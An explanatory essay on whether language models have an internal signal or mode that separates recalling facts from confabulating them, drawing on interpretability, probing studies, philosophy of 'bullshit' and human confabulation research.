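# Whether language models have a thinking mode separate from confabulation

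## What the question asks, and how a model produces an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model will usually add "Honolulu", which is correct. Given "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", it may wrongly add "Portland" because it has learned almost nothing about anyone with that name. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses both examples as illustrations. The two sentences have the same form and sound equally confident, so a reader who didn't already know the answers couldn't tell from the wording which one to trust.

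Researchers disagree about whether the difference exists inside the model. Some think a single process produces all output, true or false. Others think the model contains an internal signal of its own errors, that a gate-like mechanism determines whether it answers, or that reasoning is a separate mode from recall and guessing. Much of the disagreement arises because "separate mechanism" can mean at least four things.

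Error is the broadest category of false output. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) divides all plausible strings of text into valid ones and errors, and uses "hallucination" for one kind of error, the plausible falsehood. In its example, three popular models were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. A confabulation is a fluent false statement produced with no intent to deceive. Most papers call this a hallucination, and the two words are interchangeable except where a study narrows one of them. A lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead. A model could answer "Portland" without that belief or intent.

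Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" in a narrower sense that matters a lot for the evidence. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, they reserve the term for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model given identical instructions to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct KRAS G12C and sometimes the incorrect G12D. They exclude consistent errors learned from bad training data, cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. So a model that names the same wrong city every time confabulates in the broad sense but not in theirs. A later paper, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, keeps inconsistency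 in the definition and adds a cause, that the model answers without enough knowledge. That may well be right, but including it in the definition assumes part of the answer.

### Generating text one token at a time

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The name "Pietro Mennea", for instance, may come out as four of them: Piet, ro, Men, nea. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list that it holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Each layer updates the hidden state by addition:

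xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here xₗ is the token's hidden state after layer l, and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of the layer's two parts. The first part, attention, is the only one that copies information between positions. It computes a weight for every earlier token and adds in a transformed, weighted sum of their hidden states. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. Many researchers describe it as a kind of memory, because much of what a model has learned about the world seems to be stored in its parameters.

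After the last layer the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zᵤ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens in the older models that many of these studies use. A sampling rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while random sampling picks each token with its computed probability. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

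An exponential is never zero, so every token gets some probability, and so does every false sentence. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that such a model will therefore hallucinate at least some of the time. Suppose a model gave "Honolulu" a probability of 0.9 and "Chicago" 0.02. Random sampling would then print "Chicago" in about one run out of fifty, even though the network's computation was the same in every run.

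A chain of thought is the text a model writes on its way to an answer. Some products have the model write this text before the answer, and Anthropic calls its setting for this extended thinking. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), the post in which Anthropic introduced the setting, says that it gives "the very same model" more time and effort and does not switch to another model with a separate strategy. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current documentation, the thinking text is generated content like the answer that follows it, and users get at most a summary written by a different model. Developers cannot turn thinking off on several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, though a model may still skip it for a simple request.

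The thinking setting changes the text that comes before the answer, which can make the answer much more accurate. It is not by itself evidence of an internal mode, meaning a state of the computation that is the same across topics and would determine whether the model works out, recalls or makes up its answer. The model generates the tokens in a chain of thought in the same loop as any others, and some of them may be confabulations.

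### How a model recalls a fact

The loop doesn't explain where "Honolulu" comes from. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account. It tested GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) on about 1,200 prompts each. Each prompt gave a subject and a relation, as in "Beats Music is owned by", and the model had to supply the attribute, "Apple". The paper found that the models recall the attribute in three steps.

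In the first step, enrichment, the early layers add information associated with the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues observed this by converting the hidden state into vocabulary scores, as if it came from the final layer, and looking at the top 50 tokens. For Joe Montana in GPT-J, these included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, close to half of the top tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88 percent, while zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30 percent, so most of the enrichment comes from the MLPs.

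Next, information moves to the last position in the prompt, where the answer has to appear. Geva and colleagues traced this with attention knockout, in which they blocked the last position from attending to chosen words over a window of a few layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the words of the relation cut it by 35 to 45 percent, and blocking the subject, at somewhat later layers, cut it by up to 60 percent. These results show that information from both reaches the last position, with the relation arriving first. Geva and colleagues count the relation's arrival as their second step, while Cheang and colleagues, who build on their work, describe the middle step as subject information passing through the middle layers.

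The model then extracts the wanted attribute from the enriched subject, using attention at the last position in the upper layers. For 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update had the model's eventual answer as its top token. Extraction is more than copying, because the attention update raised the attribute to first place from an average rank of around 1,000th among the tokens in the subject's hidden state just before extraction.

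Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models answered correctly, so their account covers successful recall and leaves open what happens with Brenda Johnston. The model may run the same three steps with hardly any information to enrich the subject, or it may use a different process. Much of the later research essentially repeats their experiments on false answers.

Researchers can partly predict which subjects a model will get wrong. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of how well models recall scholarly references, recall quality follows an S-shaped curve in a combination of model size and how often the topic appears in the training data. The curve starts at a floor of "templated fabrication", rises smoothly, and levels off at a ceiling. The fit over 16 models is moderate (R² of 0.599). The smooth rise is consistent with either a gradual shift from recall to invention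 or a switch between them, because average recall would rise just as smoothly if a model either had each fact or lacked it, and had more facts about common topics.

The three steps also vary more across models and kinds of fact than they first appeared to. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that the earliest attention layers contribute more in Qwen-based models. Restoring clean values in Qwen's early attention layers brought the right answer back, yet corrupting those same layers did little harm. A more drastic test, which blocked the output of each part outright, confirmed that the layers matter. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that when a fact depends on a date, the year reaches the answer by two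 parallel routes, one through the subject and one direct, and that most queries use both.

The most troublesome finding comes from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. For 2,000 facts in each of two models, they looked for a minimal set of layers that the subject must pass through before the model can produce the right answer, and then for a second set that would also work. They found a second set for 80.1 percent of the facts in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 82.7 percent in Qwen3 8B, usually longer and deeper in the network. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether a model ever uses these second routes without intervention. But if a model can retrieve a single true fact by two routes, finding that a true answer and a false one took different routes would show rather little.

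### The tools

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to predict, in this case, whether an answer is correct. They collect hidden states from many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, train the classifier on part of the data and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts correctness on the test data, the hidden states contain information about correctness, but this does not show whether any later layer uses it.

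The usual score for a probe or other detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect, and 0.8 means the detector ranks four out of five such pairs correctly. The score depends heavily on which cases are tested. If the false answers all concern obscure people and the true ones famous people, a detector that responds only to fame will still score well at separating true answers from false ones.

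An intervention changes an internal value during a run to see whether the output changes, so it tests for a cause, while a probe can find only a correlation. Attention knockout is one example. Other interventions act on features, which are directions or units inside a model that respond to one recognisable concept. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". They also describe known-answer features, which respond to familiar names and suppress the model's tendency to decline. They say that their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

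A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Similarly, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 percent of those days. A model's confidence can be measured from its token probabilities, from a figure written in its answer, or from how far repeated answers agree in meaning, as in semantic entropy. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, and a model could be calibrated even if a single process produced all of them.

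### Four readings of "separate mechanism"

The claim that a model has a separate mechanism for making things up could mean any of the following.

1. Procedure: the program generates true and false answers by different algorithms.
2. Circuits: the algorithm is the same, but different parts of the network do the work.
3. Readable state: the hidden states differ in a way that an outside observer could use to tell the answers apart.
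4. Control: the model's own computation uses such a difference to set its output, for example to answer, hedge or decline.

The procedure reading is an engineering question that can be settled by looking at how the program runs. For a single model with a fixed sampling rule, the answer is no, because the same layers, softmax and sampling step produce both "Honolulu" and "Portland". A product that sends some questions to a search engine would be a different case, but the difference would lie in the product rather than the model.

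Testing whether true and false answers come from separate circuits requires interventions on both kinds of answer. If disabling a component disrupted true answers but not false ones, or the reverse, that would be evidence for separate circuits. The pattern would have to hold across many subjects and relations, because Hochman and colleagues found that different relations draw on different layers even when every answer is correct.

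Probes can test whether a model has a readable state, but the hard part is choosing the test cases. A high AUROC on new subjects and topics would be strong evidence if the true and false answers were matched for how famous the subjects are. If the test mixed presidents with unknown people, the same AUROC would be weak evidence, because the probe could be detecting fame.

To show control, researchers must intervene on the state that the probe reads, because even a perfectly accurate probe cannot show that the model uses the difference. If pushing that state one way makes the model decline questions it used to answer, and pushing it the other way makes the model invent birthplaces, then the model uses the difference.

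The answer can be yes under one reading of the question and no under the next. With the invented probabilities from earlier, greedy decoding produces "Honolulu" and random sampling occasionally produces "Chicago", so the procedure differs, but the circuits that computed the probabilities are identical. Different circuits also need not leave a readable sign of whether the answer is true. Hochman and colleagues found two routes for a single fact, and both end in the same correct word. Even a difference that an observer can read may not affect the output, because a hidden state carries a lot of information and later layers may not use all of it.

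A no to one reading of the question does not imply a no to the others either. The same circuit could produce both answers, running strongly for Obama and weakly for Johnston, and the difference would be readable even without a separate circuit. An internal mode has the strictest requirements. It would have to satisfy the control reading, with the same state exerting control whether the question is about a birthplace, a drug target or a dissertation.

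## The view that true and false output are made in the same way

On the simplest view, a model has no special way of making things up, because all of its output comes from one process. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version in a post on X on December 9, 2023: "In some sense, hallucination is all LLMs do." He called the models "dream machines". In his account, a prompt starts a dream, the model's vague memory of its training text usually steers the dream somewhere useful, and people complain of hallucination only when the result is factually wrong. Neowin's *Bug or a feature?* embeds the opening of the post, and Willison (2023) quotes more of it. Karpathy's remark concerns the language model itself. According to The Decoder, he accepts that hallucination is a problem for assistants built on such models and thinks developers can reduce it.

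Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), philosophers at the University of Glasgow, defend the view at length in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They write of false output that "the very same process occurs when its outputs happen to be true." The view's defenders rely on three arguments, about how models are trained, what information they have access to while running, and whether they are indifferent to truth.

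### The argument from training

A model first learns by predicting the next token in a huge body of text. For each token, the training program computes a penalty called the loss, and it adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss smaller:

loss = −log p(next token | the tokens before it)

The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the token that came next, whether or not that token makes the sentence true. Suppose that 70 percent of the training sentences with a certain opening end in a popular myth and 30 percent end in the correct answer. The lowest average loss then comes from giving the myth a probability of 0.7. Training favors the correct answer only where it is also the most common one, as with "The capital of France is". Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, points out that "Paris" will have followed those words far more often than "Berlin".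 Hicks and colleagues conclude that when a model tracks the truth, it does so "indirectly, and incidentally".

This is a fair description of the first stage of training. It is less accurate for the later stages, in which developers reward answers that human raters judge to be good or that pass automatic checks. If a mathematics problem has a known solution, the reward can depend directly on getting it right. Truth therefore plays some part in training current models, but the worry remains because human raters can still reward a convincing falsehood.

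A bigger problem is that the argument infers what the network computes from what training rewards. The training formula has no term for sport either, yet Geva and colleagues found football-related words in the network's internal representation at Joe Montana's name. The network learned these associations because they help it predict text.

A network could also learn something about the gaps in its knowledge for the same reason. Suppose a sentence about Brenda Johnston's birthplace could end with any of twenty cities, all equally likely. A model that gives each city a probability of 0.05 has an average loss of about 3.0, using natural logarithms, while one that gives Portland 0.9 and divides the rest evenly among the other cities has an average loss of about 5.0. Minimising the loss therefore favours a network that responds differently to people it has learned about and people it hasn't, though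 it doesn't train the network to write "I don't know" unless the training text does. The argument from training cannot show whether real networks have learned this. The proof that calibrated models must sometimes err cannot show it either, because it concerns how often a model is wrong and not which computation produces the error.

### The argument from the outside world

Whether a sentence is true depends on the world, but a running model has only its parameters and the text in its prompt. *Does Writing have a Future?* quotes the linguist Emily Bender as saying that language models "have no access to real-world, embodied referents", meaning the things that words stand for.

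Suppose a model correctly names the mayor of a town, and the mayor resigns overnight. If someone runs the same model on the same prompt the next morning with greedy decoding, the hidden states and the answer will be the same, but the answer will now be false. So no internal state can guarantee that an answer is true, and no probe that reads only hidden states can judge the answer correctly on both days.

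I think this rules out a perfect internal signal of truth but not an imperfect one. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, compares a model to a compass, which responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find geographic north. His example from language is "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", where the most probable next word also makes the sentence true. Facts influence what people write, which in turn determines the model's parameters, so a hidden state could carry information about the facts even if the model has no access to those facts while it runs. Such a signal would be unreliable where the training text is out of date or most writers repeat the same mistake.

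The mayor example also applies to people. Someone who hasn't heard about the resignation remembers the same name before and after it, but this hardly shows that remembering a name and inventing one are the same process. The model in the example recalled a fact that had stopped being true, while a model that guesses a birthplace may guess correctly. An internal mode would separate recall from invention, rather than true sentences from false ones. A probe that seems to detect truth may therefore detect only recall. This worry is more serious because Cheang and colleagues found that some false answers use the same recall pathways as true ones.

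A model connected to a search engine or database receives outside information during a run. Hicks and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because the model writes its query the same way it writes any other text, and may get the query wrong or misinterpret the result. They cite tests from 2023 in which GPT-4 often had difficulty putting questions into a form that Wolfram Alpha, a program for mathematical and factual queries, could use. Those tests show that a model can misuse outside information, but not that it generates the same answer with and without it. Once a relevant document is in the prompt, attention can copy the answer from it.

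### The argument from indifference

Hicks and colleagues take their main argument from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, whereas Frankfurt's bullshitter ignores it. In a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, Frankfurt adds that bullshit need not be false, but that the bullshitter always tries to deceive people about what he is up to (his "enterprise"). Fisher's example of a bullshitter is a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

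Hicks and colleagues divide bullshit into two kinds. Soft bullshit is speech or text produced without concern for its truth and without any intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. Hard bullshit includes that intention.

They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, those intentions must come from its design, which aims at text that reads like human writing. They conclude that it is indifferent to truth in both cases. They are more tentative about hard bullshit. They argue that developers select models for imitating human speech, which gives a model the function of passing for a speaker with beliefs and an agenda. They acknowledge that whether such a function counts as an intention depends on controversial theories of mind.

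Hicks and colleagues hold that a model is bullshitting even when it is right. They reject the term "hallucination" because models don't perceive anything. They also reject "confabulation" because it suggests that a model does something exceptional when its answer is false, namely fill a gap in its memory. But whether something different happens in those cases is an empirical question, and nobody can answer it by describing what the system was designed to do.

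A model could also be indifferent to truth and still have information about which of its answers are bluffs. A student bluffing through an exam may know which answers are bluffs and hand them in anyway. If a model were like this student, its hidden states would differ between bluffs and other answers, but the difference would not affect its output. So even if models are indifferent to truth, this is evidence only against the difference controlling their output, and not against it being readable from their hidden states.

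Several philosophers have replied to the bullshit thesis. Fisher agrees that models resemble bullshitters but doubts that a thing without a mind can be indifferent, or even say anything. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh" and stones on a beach may happen to spell "hi", but neither has spoken. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, also objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't fit a system that isn't an agent. Hicks and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that a rock can't care about anything either and that calling it a bullshitter would be absurd, but they answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and was built to make it convincing.

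Fisher replaces the attitude with a procedure. She defines "mindless bullshitting" as issuing propositional content in response to a fact-seeking prompt without first assessing whether that content is true or false. In her view, plain next-word generation includes no such assessment, so models bullshit by default. Developers could stop them by adding a check, such as comparing a draft with online sources before the user sees it or passing the question to a program like Wolfram Alpha. The check need not be reliable, since a person who sincerely repeats a newspaper's mistake isn't bullshitting either.

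She illustrates this with a question that has a false premise. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It produced a detailed story set in the summer of 1992, with photographers and a good-natured smile. In November it answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was on record. ChatGPT seemed to Fisher to have begun checking its answers, but she adds in a footnote that it probably had not, because other users could still get false accounts. One run in each month is also very weak evidence, since random sampling or an updated model could explain the change.

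Most of Fisher's checks are outside the network and would change only the product. Her definition also allows an internal check, which makes it more useful here than a definition based on attitudes. If a model had a state that responded to unsupported answers and stopped it from giving them, that would be control. It would still be debatable whether such a state measures truth or only familiarity.

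Routledge objects that Frankfurt's concept requires an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true but isn't bullshitting, and Routledge thinks the same of chatbots. This is a good reply to the claim about hard bullshit. It is weaker against the claim about soft bullshit, which Hicks and colleagues define without a motive, and that dispute is partly about whether the word fits. Routledge also thinks it misleading to call a model indifferent when it tracks truth indirectly, but his own comparison to a compass undermines this point, because a compass tracks north without caring where it is. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, the journal article behind this piece, Routledge (2025) argues that Fisher and other critics fail to meet the bullshit thesis on its own terms or meet it only in part. One of those critics is Tigard (2025), whose *On bullshit,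 large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* offers a guide to when the accusation is a good idea and when it isn't.

### How one procedure can run different computations

Karpathy and Hicks and colleagues are right about the procedure, which is the same for "Honolulu" and "Portland". It is tempting to infer that the same thing happens inside the network in both cases, but this doesn't follow, and one unit of an MLP is enough to show why. In a simple design the unit computes

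output = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the hidden state, and training has fixed the weights w and the number b. Suppose that w·x + b comes to 3 at Obama's name and −2 at Johnston's. The unit then outputs 3 for Obama and 0 for Johnston. The program carried out the same instruction both times, but the unit contributed to only one of the answers. (Many recent models use smoother functions, which can still leave a unit nearly silent on some inputs.) A layer has thousands of units, and the model also computes new attention weights for every prompt, so two answers could depend on largely different parts of the network.

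They could also depend on the same parts. The three arguments don't settle this, because none of them involves looking at the network.

An observer could also read the invented unit's output, which is higher for Obama. If a later layer used a low output to raise the score of the first word of "I don't know", the model would have control as well. Karpathy's description would still fit, because all of this would run in the ordinary loop. The one-process view is therefore true as a claim about procedure, and no experiment with probes could count against it. Some people who hold this view seem to mean the much stronger claim that nothing inside the model distinguishes recall from invention. That claim could be false, and it needs evidence from hidden states and interventions.

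### Human confabulation

Human memory may be an example of one process producing both true and false output while a separate process checks it. Memory researchers generally think people reconstruct memories from stored fragments and general knowledge rather than replaying a recording. Reconstruction can produce both accurate and inaccurate memories, so something else may have to sort them.

In medicine, confabulation refers more narrowly to false memories. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (2017) lists four types, which range from intrusions in memory tests to false memories that patients act on. It notes that patients feel strongly that they are right and resist correction. *Get real* (2020) describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after an artery in her brain ruptured. She repeatedly tried to leave because she was convinced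 she had to meet her patients.

The neurologist Armin Schnider attributes such cases to a failure of what he calls orbitofrontal reality filtering. On his account, the brain checks whether a memory that comes to mind relates to the present, and these patients have lost that check. His group tests for this check with two runs of a picture-recognition task, in which people must point out pictures that repeat within the current run. In the first run, they can rely on familiarity. The second run uses the same pictures, so all of them look familiar, and people have to work out which ones have already appeared in that run. *Get real* reports that the test reliably separates reality-confusing patients from healthy people.

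*Human Processing of Behaviorally Relevant and Irrelevant Absence of Expected Rewards* (2011) links the confusion to damage in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, or in areas directly connected with it. In healthy people, the filter acts 220 to 300 milliseconds into the recall of a memory. Schnider's review, *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2013), adds that the severity of a patient's amnesia is only weakly associated with disorientation, as one would expect if storing and sorting memories were at least partly separate.

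The theory remains disputed, and Schnider concedes in his review that reality filtering is not yet an acknowledged brain function. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2016) lists competing explanations, including poor monitoring of memory output, amnesia combined with weak executive control, a disturbed sense of time, and a wish to fill gaps or to see oneself in a better light. Some of the disagreement arises because, as Schnider points out, most rival theories are meant to explain why patients tell false stories, while his own work began with patients who act on them.

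*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (2015), which defends a rival account based on the sense of time, gives evidence against the idea that confabulation simply fills gaps in memory. Patients who confabulate freely about their own lives still answer "I don't know" when asked what they did on March 13, 1985, or who was president of Mexico in 1975, so a missing memory doesn't automatically produce an invented one.

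If Schnider or the monitoring theorists are right, people produce true and false output by the same process but also have a separate check on it. The fact that one process produces both would then not imply that nothing tells them apart. This gives no reason to think that language models have such a check.

Language models differ from confabulating patients in other ways too. The patients have lost an ability that healthy people have, whereas a model can fabricate while working normally and may never have had a check to lose. The patients' false memories concern their own past and plans, and they decline to answer obscure factual questions. The models in Kalai's example invented answers to such a question, which asked for the title of a dissertation. A model's confident wording is also poor evidence of anything like the patients' feeling of being right, because the model learned that wording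 from confident text.

Schnider's filter checks whether a memory is current, not whether it is true. The psychiatrist had once had patients, but she treated that old memory as current. The filter would therefore be a poor template for a mechanism that separates recalling a birthplace from inventing one. Researchers could still look for similar evidence. Brain damage can disrupt the sorting of memories more than the memories themselves, and the counterpart in a language model would be an intervention that stops it from declining unfamiliar questions without changing its correct answers.

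## The view that the model holds a sign of its own error

Many researchers think a model's hidden states contain a sign that its answer is likely to be wrong, even if a single process produces all of its output. They have mostly tested this with probes, since the claim is about a state that can be read.

### How a probe learns to detect errors

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in a hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

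p(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training sets the probe's weights w and the number b but leaves the language model unchanged. The probe gives the answer an 88 percent chance of being correct if w·h + b is 2, and a 12 percent chance if it is −2. Because the probe is linear, it can only weigh and add what is already in the hidden state. A more powerful classifier might learn to solve part of the task itself, which would make its success weaker evidence about the model.

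The training labels come from comparing the model's own answers with reference answers. The label z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is false. Training then looks for the w and b that make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

The same question can be labeled 1 for one model and 0 for another, so the probe learns about one model's errors rather than about trivia in general.

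The first studies looked for a difference between true and false statements, rather than for a sign of the model's own errors. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, and Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that simple probes could separate the two. Burns and colleagues (2023) looked for hidden knowledge without using labels. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, list all three among the studies that probed text the model had not generated. A model's hidden states could differ between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru" without containing any sign of error when the model makes something up itself. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, studied something closer to that case and report that the hidden states of LLaMA models differ between genuine and fabricated answers.

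### The signal at the answer tokens

Orgad and colleagues studied free-form answers from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two from the Mistral family and two from Llama 3. They used ten datasets covering trivia, film roles, arithmetic, common sense, film reviews and pronoun resolution. Most datasets had 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples.

Orgad and colleagues' main discovery is that probes should read the exact answer tokens, the ones that would make the answer right or wrong if they changed. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". Earlier probes usually read the last token of the answer or of the question. The table gives AUROC values for Mistral-7b-instruct. Its first row is a comparison that uses no probe, only the lowest of the model's vocabulary scores, or logits, among the exact answer tokens.

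| Detector | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Pronouns (Winobias) | Arithmetic (Math) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The signal is already fairly strong at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, so at that point the probe may be detecting only whether the subject is famous. The signal then weakens, peaks at the exact answer, falls, and rises slightly towards the end of the text. The peak suggests that the hidden state there contains information about this particular answer.

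The probe doesn't always beat the model's output probabilities. For the base version of Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84, while the lowest token probability in the exact answer had an AUROC of 0.85. So for some models and questions, the hidden state offers little beyond what an observer could get from the output probabilities.

Orgad and colleagues then tested whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another. The probes rarely outperformed the best logit-based detector, which needs no training. Most of their AUROC values were above 0.5, but the scoring was generous because the researchers counted a reversed signal as a success. A probe with an AUROC of 0.3 on the new data, for example, received 0.7.

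Probes transferred to some extent only between tasks that need similar skills, as they did among the three datasets that test recall of facts and among those that test common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms and no universal one. This counts against an internal mode, which would have to be the same state whether the model was recalling a birthplace or working out a sum. The evidence isn't decisive, because a probe trained on a single dataset may rely on features peculiar to it. Orgad and colleagues suggest that training on more varied data could improve transfer.

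They also asked whether hidden states reveal what kind of error a model is prone to. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. A probe could identify the questions on which a model gave more than ten different answers, with AUROC values of 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models. These scattered answers are close to what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulation. The probe did much worse, with values of 0.59 to 0.67, at identifying questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Such repeated mistakes may come from something false in the training text.

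In a last experiment, the probe chose among the 30 sampled answers. With Mistral-7b-instruct, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, mainly those where the model usually gave a wrong answer or gave no single answer consistently. It hardly helped where the model was usually right. So the probe could sometimes pick out the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one more often.

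### Where the signal comes from

A probe that reads "Hartford" might be using the link between the answer and the question, or something about the answer alone. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that which one it uses varies by case. They tested 12 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four question-answering datasets (PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions). They used 2,000 training and 2,000 test samples from each dataset.

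Luo and colleagues began by estimating how much attention to the question's key words contributed to the probe's output. The estimates had two peaks, one near zero and one much higher. They took this as a hint that there were two sources of information rather than one of varying strength.

Luo and colleagues followed this up with attention knockout, the method that Geva and colleagues had used on recall. In "What is the capital of South Carolina?", the key words are "capital" and "South Carolina". For a probe that reads layer k, they blocked all later positions from attending to those words in layers 1 to k, and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. They called the case question-anchored if it did and answer-anchored if it did not. The probe's probabilities shifted a lot in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in answer-anchored ones. Blocking randomly chosen words of the question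 had little effect in either group.

This separation is limited evidence, because Luo and colleagues defined the groups by the effect of the knockout. Two further tests are more independent of that definition. In the first, they replaced the subject of questions the model had answered correctly with a subject from another question, which made the original answer wrong. For example, "Columbia" might then follow a question about a different state. The probe's prediction flipped much more often in question-anchored cases. In the second test, they deleted the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's predictions again changed substantially in question-anchored cases and stayed almost the same in the others.

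So some verdicts depend on the answer text alone, and it is not obvious how they could be accurate, since the word "Columbia" doesn't show which state the question was about. One possible explanation is that the answer repeats part of the question. The sample answer that Luo and colleagues print goes on to mention the South Carolina State House, which would reveal the state. Another is that the probe has learned which kinds of names and phrases tend to appear in false answers.

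Question-anchored answers were also more often correct and concerned more popular subjects, while answer-anchored ones tended to concern obscure subjects. But the pathways describe how information reaches the probe, not how the model arrived at its answer, and both groups contain correct answers. The question-anchored pathway therefore shouldn't be equated with recall, or the answer-anchored pathway with invention.

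Luo and colleagues found that a second probe could predict from ordinary hidden states which group a case belonged to. Its AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 across the three models with figures in the main results. They call this the model's "intrinsic awareness" of the distinction, which is too strong, because the result shows only that an observer can predict the group. The groups also differ in popularity, so the second probe may partly be detecting that.

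The distinction is useful in any case. With Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.70. Two specialised probes, combined according to the predicted group, reached 0.75. A method that adjusts the attention from the answer to the question, also according to the predicted group, reached 0.79. It would be hard to explain why separating the cases helps this much if the probe's information came from a single source.

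### Right answers that the model never gives

Most of these tests compare answers to different questions, so the fame of the subject remains a worry. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, largely remove it by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. They define a model's knowledge of a fact, K, by how well some score ranks the candidate answers:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

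K is 1 when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can use hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher K than any external one.

They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on roughly 1,700 questions about who someone's spouse was, which company made a product, which record label an artist was on, or who wrote a book. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and had a language model mark them against the reference answer. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it by hand.

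Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores. The first was the probability of generating the answer, and the second was the same probability adjusted for length. The third, P(True), was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe, which they trained mostly on questions the model could answer, with one right and one wrong answer to each, so that it would learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones rather than easy questions from hard ones.

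Their example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", put to Gemma. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Two candidate answers were right, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four were wrong, which gives eight right-wrong pairs. Gemma's probability of generating "BMW" was 0.761, against 0.012 for "Volvo" and almost zero for "Volvo Buses". "Volvo" outranked three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" outranked none, so K was 3/8. P(True) did better, with 5/8, but gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 0.980. The probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones, for a K of 1, although Gemma had not produced "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts.

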